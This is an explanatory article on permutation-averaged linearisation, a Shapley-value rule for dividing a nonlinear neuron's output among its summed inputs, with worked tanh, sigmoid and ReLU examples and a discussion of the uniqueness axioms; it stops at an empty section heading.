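# Permutation-averaged linearisation: dividing a nonlinear unit's output among its inputs

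## Why is it hard to say which input produced a neuron's output?

Permutation-averaged linearisation is a rule for dividing an artificial neuron's output among the quantities the neuron adds together. A rule is needed because the neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum, which leaves no obvious way to tell how much of the output each quantity produced. Researchers use the rule to work out how a neural network arrived at a result. They first used it this way in 2018, in a method for interpreting networks that process text.

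### What a unit computes

An artificial neuron, or unit, receives several numbers, its inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, a number set during training, then adds up the products and a bias, which doesn't depend on the inputs. This sum is usually called the pre-activation, as in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It can be written as S = y1 + ... + yn, where each term yi is usually a weight times an input, but can also be the bias or the sum of several products. The unit then applies a fixed function f to S and outputs f(S).

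Three choices of f matter here. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape but runs from -1 to 1 and passes through zero. Both curves are steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so when z is already far from zero, moving it further out hardly changes the unit's output (the unit "saturates"). The rectified linear unit, ReLU, is max(0, z), which is zero when z is negative and z otherwise. ReLU and its variants have largely replaced tanh inside deep networks because tanh saturates, according to *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026). But researchers first used the rule on tanh, and tanh shows the difficulty well.

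*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a whole network as a list of numbers, one per input, each giving that input's contribution to the prediction. For a single unit, the list has one number per term, and that number is the term's share.

Such a list can help people judge when to trust a network's prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can see which part of an image led a network to predict a medical condition. Developers also use attributions to debug models. More recently, the aim has often been to oversee AI systems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B to find the ones behind a given behaviour. On a test of whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, about a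 hundred neurons were enough to control what it did.

Saying what a term contributed requires comparing the output with the term to the output without it. The baseline is the value that counts as "term absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by imagining that the cause is absent and seeing what changes. For an image-recognition network, they use an all-black image as the baseline. For a term inside a unit, the baseline is usually zero, which means leaving the term out of the sum. With every term absent, the output is f(0), so the amount to divide among the terms is f(S) - f(0).

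Completeness is the property that the shares sum exactly to that amount. For tanh and ReLU, f(0) is zero, so the shares add up to the whole output. For the sigmoid, they add up to the output minus 0.5. Completeness gives the shares a scale, so a share of 0.3 means a change of 0.3 in the output, and a negative share means that the term lowered the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same point about magnitude and sign. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls the baseline the "reference" and completeness "summation-to-delta".

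### Why a bend in the function causes trouble

A linear unit, f(z) = z, with terms 2 and -0.5 has an output of 1.5. (Inputs of 4 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and -0.5 would produce these terms.) Removing the 2 lowers the output by 2, and removing the -0.5 raises it by 0.5, whether or not the other term is present. Each term is therefore its own share of the output, and no rule is needed to divide it. This is why, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, people who work with linear models routinely read off each coefficient times its feature value. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) addresses the same problem in finance and gives the example of a company whose profit is the sum of the profits of its independent divisions.

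When a term y joins other terms that add up to P, f changes by f(P + y) - f(P), which is called the marginal difference of y. For a straight line f(z) = az + c, this equals ay, which doesn't depend on P. Straight lines are the only continuous functions for which this is always true. (If the difference never depends on P, then g(z) = f(z) - f(0) satisfies g(P + y) = g(P) + g(y), and the only continuous solutions of that equation are multiples of z.) So the marginal difference can depend on P for every continuous f that isn't a straight line, not just tanh, although the partial sums of a particular set of terms may all fall on a straight part of f.

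When the same two terms, 2 and -0.5, go through tanh, the output is tanh(1.5) = 0.905. Adding the 2 first raises the output from 0 to tanh(2) = 0.964, and adding the -0.5 then lowers it by 0.059, to 0.905. In this order, nearly all of the change comes from the 2. Adding the -0.5 first lowers the output from 0 to tanh(-0.5) = -0.462, and adding the 2 then raises it by 1.367, to 0.905. The -0.5 now has nearly eight times the effect it had in the first order, and the 2 has a share larger than any output tanh can produce.

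The arithmetic is right both times, and both pairs of shares sum to 0.905. What differs is the part of the curve on which each step falls. Half a unit of input counts for little between 2 and 1.5, where tanh is almost flat, and for a lot between 0 and -0.5, where it is steep. The other functions give the following shares for the same terms:

| Function | Term added first | Share of 2 | Share of -0.5 | f(S) - f(0) |
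|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) = z | either | 2 | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.964 | -0.059 | 0.905 |
| tanh | -0.5 | 1.367 | -0.462 | 0.905 |
| sigmoid | 2 | 0.381 | -0.063 | 0.318 |
| sigmoid | -0.5 | 0.440 | -0.122 | 0.318 |
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU | -0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With ReLU, adding the negative term first gives it no share of the output, because the function is already at zero and cannot go lower. If both terms were positive, either order would give the same division, because ReLU is linear for positive inputs.

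The two orders differ only in which term receives the effect of having both present at once. On its own, the 2 would move tanh by 0.964 and the -0.5 would move it by -0.462. These sum to 0.502, which is 0.403 less than the actual output of 0.905. The missing 0.403 is the joint effect, and whichever term comes second receives all of it. The 2 therefore gets 0.964 if it comes first and 1.367 if it comes second, while the -0.5 gets -0.462 if it comes first and -0.059 if it comes second. For a straight line the joint effect is zero. For a nonlinear function we have to choose how to divide it, and completeness doesn't determine the choice, because giving any number t to the 2 and 0.905 - t to the -0.5 would satisfy it.

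One way to avoid the problem is to design a model whose last step is a plain sum. *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State-Niche Correlation* (2026) describes such a model of how cells in a tumour influence one another. It applies every nonlinear step before adding the contributions together, so each contribution can be read directly. This isn't an option for an existing language model, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, still describe attributing a language model's outputs to its internal computations as an open problem.

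Researchers who study such models often replace them with something more linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained components called features to stand in for a model's neurons, and held most of the remaining nonlinear operations fixed for the prompt under study. Each feature's pre-activation is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, only the pre-activation is linear. The feature still passes that sum through a nonlinear function, so the method divides the pre-activation among the earlier features but does not divide the feature's output.

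Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, kept the original neurons. They split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces and asked how the pieces interact. They think the connections leading into the neurons should be easy to follow because they are nearly linear. The interactions inside the neurons could be far messier, because there a nonlinear function acts on contributions from many pieces at once. They see some hope in the fact that a network that runs unrelated computations through the same neurons does better if these don't interfere. A rough measure of overlap supported this in the first layer, where most pairs of pieces interacted weakly, but the second layer had many more strong interactions. The measure doesn't track effects on the model's output. Whether anyone can interpret the interactions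 well enough is still an open question, and Bushnaq and colleagues write that they "cannot provide a real answer to it yet".

### Taking the terms in one order

The simplest way to settle who gets the joint effect is to pick an order and stick to it. The fixed-order rule gives term k the marginal difference

share of yk = f(y1 + ... + yk) - f(y1 + ... + y(k-1)),

that is, the output with the first k terms present minus the output with the first k - 1. For the first term the subtracted part is f(0). Completeness follows at once. Write the shares out for three terms:

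[f(y1) - f(0)] + [f(y1 + y2) - f(y1)] + [f(y1 + y2 + y3) - f(y1 + y2)].

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only f(y1 + y2 + y3) - f(0). The cancellation works for any f, any number of terms and any order. This generality makes the rule attractive, but it is also a weakness, because the cancellation gives no reason to choose one order over another.

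Moehle and colleagues describe the same procedure in investment analysis, where it is called sequential attribution, and object that it is unfair. In their example, an investment process has two features. Either one alone raises performance from 0 to 1, and adding the other has no further effect. Whichever feature is listed first therefore gets all the credit, even though the investments are the same in either order.

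A fixed order can still be useful. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) discusses Break Down, a method that explains a prediction as a sequence of steps, where each feature moves the result up or down from where the previous one left it. A well-chosen order makes the explanation easier to follow, but the reader's picture of the model then depends on that order, and the arithmetic alone can't justify the choice.

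Text seems to provide an order for the inputs, since words come in a sequence. Murdoch and Szlam (2017) relied on that order in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) were then a standard tool for language tasks, though transformers have since largely replaced them. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a running memory, the cell state, from each word to the next. After the last word, it applies tanh to the cell state as a step in computing its prediction. Murdoch and Szlam wanted to know which words had determined the prediction, partly to understand individual decisions and partly because simple pattern matching takes less computation than running an LSTM.

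They tried two versions of the rule, both taking the words in reading order. In the first, a word's share is the tanh of the cell state just after the network has read the word, minus the tanh of the cell state just before. The network really passed through these states, but the shares don't account for how much of a word's contribution it later discards. In the second, they write the final cell state as a sum with one term per word, each already reduced by whatever the network forgot afterwards, and take differences of tanh between successive partial sums. Most of these partial sums are hypothetical states that the network need not have passed through.

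To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to pick out phrases that consistently pointed to one answer, then built a classifier that only looks for these phrases in a ranked list. On Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, the LSTM was right 95.3% of the time. The phrase-matcher was right 86.5% of the time with the second version of the scores, 81.2% with the first, and 65.0% with scores from gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each word's representation). On questions about films the ranking was the same, at 74.3%, 69.4% and 57.4%, against 80.1% for the LSTM. On a smaller set of film-review sentences the first version did slightly better than the second, 77.4% to 76.2%. So the scores do carry information about what the LSTM responds to. But the tests don't establish that reading order is the right order, because they compared the scores with gradients, not with the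 same differences taken backwards or shuffled. Also, when tanh acts on the final cell state it receives only a total, which does not depend on the order in which the words' contributions are added.

For most units, the inputs have no natural order. A neuron in a language model typically adds thousands of inputs in a single operation, and their order doesn't affect the sum. The positions of pixels in an image don't determine which pixel comes first. Some units in an LSTM have the same problem, because at each step they add a contribution from the current word, a contribution from everything before it, and a bias, all at once. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) faced this in *Beyond Word Importance* when they tried to separate the effect of a chosen phrase from the effect of the rest of the text. Their terms, up to four per unit, had "no clear ordering", so they averaged over all possible orders.

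## How does averaging over orderings divide the output?

Murdoch and colleagues averaged over orderings because their terms had no natural order. A unit could have a bias, a term from the current word, and two terms from earlier steps, one carrying the effect of the chosen phrase and the other the effect of the remaining text.

### The formula

For a tanh unit with n terms, the share of term yk is

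L(yk) = (1/M) × Σ [tanh(yπ(1) + ... + yπ(p)) - tanh(yπ(1) + ... + yπ(p-1))],

where the sum Σ runs over all orderings of the terms. M is the number of orderings, n! = n × (n-1) × ... × 1. The symbol π stands for one ordering, and π(j) is the number of the term in place j. The letter p is the place of yk itself. The first tanh therefore acts on the terms up to and including yk, and the second on the terms before it. Their difference is the marginal difference of yk in that order. For example, if the order is y3, y1, y2, then π(1) = 3, the term y1 has p = 2, and its marginal difference is tanh(y3 + y1) - tanh(y3). If yk comes first, no terms precede it and the second tanh is tanh(0).

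Nothing here depends on tanh. For any f, with P for the sum of the terms before yk, the rule is

share of yk = the average, over all orderings, of f(P + yk) - f(P).

Game theorists use the same kind of average, the Shapley value, to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. With two terms there are only two orders, and the rule becomes

share of y1 = 1/2 × ([f(y1) - f(0)] + [f(y2 + y1) - f(y2)]).

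When tanh is applied to the sum of the terms 2 and -0.5, the 2 changes the output by 0.964 if it comes first and by 1.367 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 1.166. The -0.5 changes the output by -0.462 or -0.059, so its share is -0.260. Each share is 0.202 higher than the term's effect alone, and this difference is half of the joint effect of 0.403. For the same terms, the shares are 0.410 and -0.093 with the sigmoid, and 1.75 and -0.25 with ReLU.

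Shrikumar and colleagues published the two-term average in 2017 as the RevealCancel rule, slightly before contextual decomposition appeared. The rule sums the positive and negative terms separately, then averages each total's effect on its own with its effect once the other is present. For 2 and -0.5, with a baseline of zero, this gives the same 1.166 and -0.260. The formula of Murdoch and colleagues allows more than two terms and doesn't sort them by sign, so the chosen phrase keeps its own term whether its contribution is positive or negative.

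A later version of contextual decomposition dropped the averaging. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits each internal quantity of a transformer into a part of interest and a remainder. The part of interest gets whatever it would produce alone, and the remainder gets everything else, which amounts to a fixed order with the part of interest first. Such an order is easier to defend with two parts than with four, because the researcher's question already sets one of them apart. However, the shares found by asking about each part in turn don't sum to the full output. In the tanh example, each term would get only what it produces alone, and both answers would leave out the joint effect.

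### Why the shares add up

In any single ordering, the marginal differences of all n terms telescope, as they do in the fixed-order rule, and leave f(S) - f(0). Averaging preserves this. Write d(k, π) for the marginal difference of yk in the ordering π. The total of the shares is then

Σk (1/n!) Σπ d(k, π) = (1/n!) Σπ Σk d(k, π) = (1/n!) × n! × [f(S) - f(0)] = f(S) - f(0).

The first step swaps two finite sums. The second step uses the telescoping, which leaves the same amount in each of the n! orderings. *Privilege Scores* (2025) gives the same proof for Shapley values in general. In the tanh example, the shares are 1.1656 and -0.2605 to four decimals, and they sum to 0.9051.

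The proof of completeness works for any weights on the orderings that sum to 1, even if most of them are zero, so completeness doesn't justify equal weights. When one of the terms was a bias, Murdoch and colleagues kept only the orderings with the bias first, and reported better results. The argument for equal weights is that they give no term a privileged place, since each comes first in 1/n of the orderings, second in 1/n, and so on.

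For the sigmoid, the shares add up to 0.5 less than the output, but Murdoch and colleagues write each sigmoid gate of the LSTM as a sum of shares with no remainder. Applying the averaging formula to a gate therefore requires either adding the missing 0.5 to one of the shares or keeping it as a separate constant.

### From orderings to sets

Going through the orderings one by one repeats a lot of arithmetic, because the marginal difference for yk depends only on which terms come before it, not their order. With four terms, y3 has the same marginal difference in the order y1, y2, y3, y4 as in the order y2, y1, y3, y4, because the terms before it add up to y1 + y2 in both cases.

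Let T be the set of those terms and |T| its size. The terms in T have |T|! possible arrangements. Then comes yk, and the remaining n - |T| - 1 terms have (n - |T| - 1)! arrangements. So |T|!(n - |T| - 1)! of the n! orderings have exactly T before yk. Grouping them gives

share of yk = Σ over T of [|T|!(n - |T| - 1)!/n!] × [f(P + yk) - f(P)],

where P is now the sum of the terms in T, and T runs over every set that leaves out yk, including the empty set. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this counting argument to connect the two forms of the Shapley value.

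With three terms, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one term, and 1/3 for the set with both other terms. With n terms, the weights for all sets of a given size add up to 1/n, because yk is equally likely to take any position in the ordering. Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, contrast this with dropout, a training technique that switches each input off at random and independently. If dropout keeps each input with probability one half, it usually keeps about half of them and, when there are many, rarely keeps only one or two. A random ordering makes every number of earlier terms equally likely, so yk's share depends as much on its effect when few other terms are present as on its effect when many are.

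The set form saves work because it computes each value of f only once. Each ordering uses n + 1 values, from f(0) to f(S), so computing all n! orderings separately takes (n + 1)! evaluations. But there are only 2^n sets of terms, so there are at most 2^n different partial sums, and the stored values can be reused to compute the shares of all n terms.

| Terms | Orderings | Values of f, listing orderings | Values of f, using sets |
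|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 120 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 39,916,800 | 1,024 |

*Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) gives the same reason for preferring the sum over sets. The sixteen values for an LSTM unit with four terms are easy to compute, but the number doubles with each added term, which rules out the exact calculation for a neuron with thousands of inputs.

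### A unit whose output is zero

Li and Cui work through a ReLU unit with inputs -1, 2 and -1 and weights 1, 2 and 3, so its terms are -1, 4 and -3. The unit also has a bias of -1, which is present from the start and takes no share. The pre-activation is -1 and the output is 0. The six orderings are as follows:

| Order | Running sum, from the bias | ReLU of the sum | Change due to -1 | Change due to 4 | Change due to -3 |
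|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1, 4, -3 | -1, -2, 2, -1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | -2 |
| -1, -3, 4 | -1, -2, -5, -1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, -1, -3 | -1, 3, 2, -1 | 0, 3, 2, 0 | -1 | 3 | -2 |
| 4, -3, -1 | -1, 3, 0, -1 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | -3 |
| -3, -1, 4 | -1, -4, -5, -1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -3, 4, -1 | -1, -4, 0, -1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | -1/6 | 4/3 | -7/6 |

The shares sum to zero, which matches the unit's output only because the unit also outputs zero with the bias alone. With a bias of +1, the starting output would be 1 and the shares would sum to the final output minus 1, so Li and Cui's statement that a unit's shares always sum to its output doesn't hold in general.

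The set form gives the same result with less work. Of the eight possible sets, only two bring the unit above zero: the 4 alone, which gives 3, and the 4 with the -1, which gives 2. The share of the 4 is 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × 2 = 4/3. The weights must be unequal for the shares to sum to the amount being divided, which is zero here. If each of the four sets that can precede a term had a weight of 1/4, the shares would be -1/4, 5/4 and -5/4, which sum to -1/4.

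Terms can have nonzero shares in an output of 0 because the shares are averages over combinations that did not occur. On its own, the 4 would have switched the unit on, and the -3 did most to prevent it. If the terms had been -1, -4 and -3, no combination would have brought the unit above zero, so every share would have been zero. The output is 0 in both cases, but the shares distinguish a unit in which some terms cancelled another from one that no combination of its terms would have switched on.

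That difference isn't always worth recording. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that fires only above a threshold, where anything below it is noise. Non-zero shares then pass the noise on to the inputs. The researchers saw signs of this in a network they had trained to recognise short patterns in simulated DNA. The scores were noisier when they used the two-order average throughout the network than when they switched its two convolutional layers, which may act as pattern detectors, to the ratio rule. The ratio rule divides the change in output in proportion to the terms, so every share is zero when the output hasn't changed. But on handwritten digits, where they used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, replacing the average with the ratio rule in various layers made the scores worse. The non-zero shares of a silent unit can therefore be either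 information or noise, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

Li and Cui used these shares to train networks. Training adjusts a network's weights according to the slope of its units' outputs. A silent ReLU has a slope of zero, so its weights don't change. They replaced the ordinary slope with one that isn't zero when the unit is silent, which they derived from an approximate formula for the shares. After training on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, their networks classified about 86% of test images correctly, the same as networks with the ordinary slope. They also built a new activation function from the formula, and it was more accurate than ReLU on small colour photographs with almost every training setting they tried. These networks were small even for 2019. The results are also weak evidence that the shares explain a unit's output well, since a slope can help training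 whether or not the shares divide the output sensibly.

### How large a share can be

No share can be larger in size than the width of the range of f, which is 2 for tanh and 1 for the sigmoid. A marginal difference is one value of f minus another, so if every value of f lies between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, the size of the difference is at most b - a. A share is an average of marginal differences, so the same limit applies to it. In the first example, the 2 can therefore have a share of 1.166 even though the output of tanh never reaches 1.

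Shares come close to the limit when one large term outweighs several opposing ones. For example, a tanh unit might have the terms 100, -10, -10 and -10. The 100 moves the output from 0 to almost 1 if it comes first, and from almost -1 to almost 1 if it comes later. It comes first in a quarter of the orderings, so its share is about 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75. Each -10 has a share of about -0.25, so the four shares sum to about 1.

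The slope of f also limits the shares, even for ReLU, whose output has no upper bound. The slopes of tanh and ReLU never exceed 1, so neither a marginal difference nor a share is ever larger in size than the term it belongs to. Tanh, ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease as their input grows, so a positive term cannot have a negative share. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, a positive term can have a negative share because GELU dips slightly before it rises.

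### Is it really a linearisation?

Murdoch and colleagues call the procedure "linearizing" because it turns a function of a sum into a sum with one part per term. This is useful in an LSTM, which multiplies the outputs of units together. Once each output is a sum, the product expands into products of one term from each unit, and Murdoch and colleagues can sort these into those that come from the chosen phrase and those that don't.

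Each share depends on every term, although the notation L(yk) suggests a function of yk alone. In the tanh example, the term 2 has a share of 1.166 when the other term is -0.5, but its share would be 0.964 if the other term were 0, and 0.744 if it were 0.5. Doubling both terms, to 4 and -1, raises the larger share only from 1.166 to 1.378, so the shares do not scale with the terms either. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found the word "linearisation" "slightly confusing" because the functions L are still nonlinear. They wrote "factorise" instead, which is also confusing because the result is a sum and not a product.

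Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, linearise in the stricter sense. They study what each sensor contributes in self-driving car networks that combine camera, radar and laser data. They first run the network on all the data and record the ratio of output to input at every activation function. Then they replace each function with multiplication by its recorded ratio and pass each sensor's part through separately. For tanh at 1.5 the ratio is 0.603, so this method would multiply both the 2 and the -0.5 by 0.603. With the ratio held fixed, doubling a term doubles its part of the output, whatever the other term is. But the ratio still depends on the full sum, so it has to be recorded again for each new input.

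## In what sense are the shares Shapley values?

Cooperative game theory studies how groups divide what they earn together. A cooperative game has a set of players and a function v that gives the worth of every group of players, called a coalition. The empty coalition is worth zero. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players who are worth 7, 11 and 14 on their own. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Giving each player what they are worth alone would require 32, but only 25 is available.

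In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Player 1 adds 7 when joining first or second and 2 when joining last, so the average is 16/3. The other two receive 25/3 and 34/3, and the payments sum to 25. Shapley justified the formula by listing properties a division should have and proving that only this formula has them all.

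### The unit's game

To turn a unit into a game, let its terms be the players, and let a coalition T be worth the change in output that it would produce by itself:

v(T) = f(sum of the terms in T) - f(0).

The empty coalition is then worth zero, as the definition requires, and all the terms together are worth f(S) - f(0), the amount to divide. When yk joins a coalition whose terms sum to P, the worth rises by

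[f(P + yk) - f(0)] - [f(P) - f(0)] = f(P + yk) - f(P),

which is the marginal difference of yk. Both the permutation-averaged rule and the Shapley value average this quantity over all orderings with equal weights, so the share of yk is exactly its Shapley value in this game. This holds for any f, even one that jumps or sometimes decreases.

Game theorists studied games of this form long before anyone applied them to neurons. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, calls them scalar measure games and gives weighted voting as an example. Each player holds some votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A unit that outputs 1 when its sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise works the same way, except that its terms can be negative.

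Murdoch and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their formula could be viewed as "an approximation" to Shapley values. They didn't explain the word, but the two papers they cited are about explaining whole models' predictions, so they probably had a different game in mind. In that game, the players are the words of the text, and a coalition's value is the output of the entire LSTM when only those words are present. Finding its Shapley values exactly means running the network on many incomplete texts. Contextual decomposition instead divides each unit's output as the network reads the full text, and its results may differ from those Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that working layer by layer loses the guarantees of Shapley's theorem, because the result depends on how the network arranges its calculation as well as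 on the function it computes.

Jumelet and colleagues described only the averaging step, and wrote that it "corresponds to the calculation of the Shapley values". This is correct for a single unit. In *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) call the share of a gate's term a Shapley value and the decomposition of the whole LSTM an approximation. In their LSTMs, the part due to the chosen words and the remainder added up to the real output with a relative error below 0.00001. As they note, this check can't detect credit assigned to the wrong part, because the total stays the same.

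### Four axioms and what they mean for a neuron

Rozemberczki and colleagues state Shapley's theorem with four axioms. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list had three because the first combined efficiency with the null-player axiom.

Efficiency means that the payments sum to the worth of the full group. For a neuron this is completeness.

Symmetry means that two players receive equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Two equal terms must therefore have equal shares, whatever their order in the list. Unequal terms can also meet this condition. If a unit fires at 3 and its terms are 2 and 1, neither term can fire it alone but both together can, so each has a share of 1/2.

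A null player never changes the worth of any coalition and must receive nothing. For a neuron, a term y is null if f(P + y) = f(P) for every partial sum P of the other terms. A zero term is always null, and a nonzero term is also null if f is constant between P and P + y for every such P.

Additivity requires that if we add the worths of every coalition in two games with the same players, each player's payment in the combined game is the sum of their payments in the separate games. For example, z = ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z), so a linear unit is the difference of two ReLU units. With terms 2 and -0.5, the shares are 1.75 and -0.25 in ReLU(z), and -0.25 and 0.25 in ReLU(-z). Subtracting gives 2 and -0.5, the correct shares for the linear unit. The axiom is useful in a network because a later unit typically adds up the outputs of many earlier units with the same inputs. We can divide each output separately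 and then add the weighted shares.

Additivity is the axiom that game theorists have questioned most. In *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, Airiau asks what adding two games means, and notes that people may behave in a combined game in ways unrelated to their behaviour in either game alone. This worry doesn't apply to neurons, since their terms don't choose how to behave.

Each axiom excludes a rule that the other three allow. The fixed-order rule breaks only symmetry. Dividing f(S) - f(0) equally among all the terms breaks only the null-player axiom, and giving each term the effect it has on its own, f(y) - f(0), breaks only efficiency. Dividing f(S) - f(0) equally among the terms that aren't null breaks only additivity.

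### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof that Airiau presents builds every game out of simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a set T, a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we multiply these worths by a number α. Players outside T never change a coalition's worth, so they receive nothing. Members of T are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts. By efficiency those amounts sum to α, so each member must receive α divided by the size of T.

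With n players there are 2^n - 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty set of players, and every game can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The payments in each term are already determined, so by additivity their sum gives the payments in the whole game.

For the tanh unit with terms 2 and -0.5, the multiples are 0.964 for the 2 alone, -0.462 for the -0.5 alone, and 0.403 for the pair. The 0.403 is the joint effect, and the proof shows why each term must get half of it.

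With more terms, each set's multiple is its worth minus the multiples of the smaller sets inside it. For the silent ReLU unit of Li and Cui, with terms -1, 4 and -3 and a bias of -1, the nonzero multiples are 3 for the 4 alone, -1 for the 4 with the -1, -3 for the 4 with the -3, and 1 for all three terms. Splitting each multiple equally among the terms in its set gives the 4 a share of 3 - 1/2 - 3/2 + 1/3 = 4/3, the same as its average over the six orderings.

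### A unit that fires at 3

Suppose a unit has terms 3 and 1, and outputs 1 if their sum is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Adding the 3 changes the output from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second. Adding the 1 never changes the output, so the 1 is a null player. The Shapley shares are therefore 1 for the 3 and 0 for the 1. The ratio rule, which divides the output in proportion to the terms, gives them 3/4 and 1/4, so the null player gets a nonzero share.

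*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) connects additive ways of sharing a cost with ways of rationing a limited supply, which helps to explain the difference between the Shapley shares and the ratio rule. Suppose two people claim 3 units and 1 unit of something, and the units are handed out in sequence. If the people queue in a random order, the third unit always goes to the person claiming 3, who takes units 1 to 3 if first and units 2 to 4 if second. This corresponds to the Shapley shares. If every unit is instead split in proportion to the claims, the third unit is split 3 to 1, which corresponds to the ratio rule.

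How much the test counts against the ratio rule depends on what "null" means. In the game, a term is null if it makes no difference at its actual size. Sundararajan and Najmi use a weaker axiom that requires a zero share only for a variable the function ignores at every value. The second term isn't null in that sense, because it would fire the unit by itself if it were 3. The ratio rule satisfies the weaker axiom and fails only the game's stronger one.

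The stronger axiom doesn't separate the two rules for every f. It can do so only if a non-zero term is null while the unit's output differs from f(0). Tanh and the sigmoid always increase, so only a zero term can be null, and both rules give it a share of zero. The same is true of GELU without a bias, which equals f(0) only when its input is zero. A ReLU unit without a bias can have non-zero null terms, but only when no combination of its terms has a positive sum. Its output and all the shares under either rule are then zero.

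Among functions that never decrease, the axiom can distinguish the rules only if f has flat stretches at two different heights. A step function and a ReLU capped at 6 both have them. If the terms are 8 and -1, the capped ReLU outputs 6 with or without the -1. The Shapley shares are 6 and 0, while the ratio rule gives 6.86 and -0.86.

### Does uniqueness hold for neurons?

Shapley's theorem is about rules that apply to all games, whereas a unit only produces games of the form f(sum). This is hardly a restriction if f can be any function. For example, the terms 1, 2 and 4 form seven non-empty coalitions, each with a different sum. We can give each coalition any worth by choosing f at those seven sums, so every three-player game is the game of some unit.

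The theorem weakens when f is restricted to a particular class. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) considers games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and extra players never do harm. Step units with positive terms are of this kind. Shapley's axioms don't determine a unique rule for these games because additivity rarely applies. Adding two of them usually gives a game in which some coalition is worth 2, which is outside the class. For example, a unit that fires at 3, with terms 2, 1 and 1, has Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dividing the output equally among the terms that aren't null gives 1/3 each, and within this class that rule also satisfies all four axioms. The 1975 paper changes one of the axioms, which makes the Shapley value the unique rule again.

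For functions that always increase, such as tanh, the ratio rule also satisfies all four axioms when the terms are held fixed. Its shares sum to f(S) - f(0), equal terms get equal shares, and a term of zero gets no share. It is also additive, because adding two functions adds the amounts to divide and doesn't change the proportions. So the four axioms don't determine which rule to use for a tanh unit unless we also require the rule to work for other functions, such as steps. More generally, Sundararajan and Najmi observe that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms when the inputs are continuous.

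We can prove that the shares are unique using only tanh units. Airiau describes a theorem by the game theorist Roger Myerson that uses one axiom besides efficiency, balanced contributions. It requires that, for any two players, the first player's share changes by the same amount, up or down, when the second leaves as the second's does when the first leaves. Removing a term from a tanh unit leaves a tanh unit with fewer terms, so we never need another function to apply this axiom. With one term, efficiency determines the share. With two, balanced contributions determines the difference between the shares and efficiency determines their sum. The same argument extends to larger units one term at a time.

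In the example with terms 2 and -0.5, removing the -0.5 lowers the share of the 2 from 1.166 to 0.964. Removing the 2 lowers the share of the -0.5 from -0.260 to -0.462. Both shares fall by 0.202, whereas under the ratio rule they would fall by 0.243 and 0.160.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the original four axioms fix the Shapley value of a game even if they are applied only to that game, the games that remain when players leave, and the sums and differences of these games. Hart reports another way to obtain the value, using a potential that assigns one number to each game. A player's payment is the drop in that number when the player leaves, and the payments must sum to the worth of the full group. For the tanh unit, the potential is 0.964 with the input 2 alone, -0.462 with the input -0.5 alone, and 0.704 with both. The share of the input 2 is therefore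 0.704 + 0.462 = 1.166, as before. This method also needs only the unit and its versions with inputs removed.

### Is it the only correct answer?

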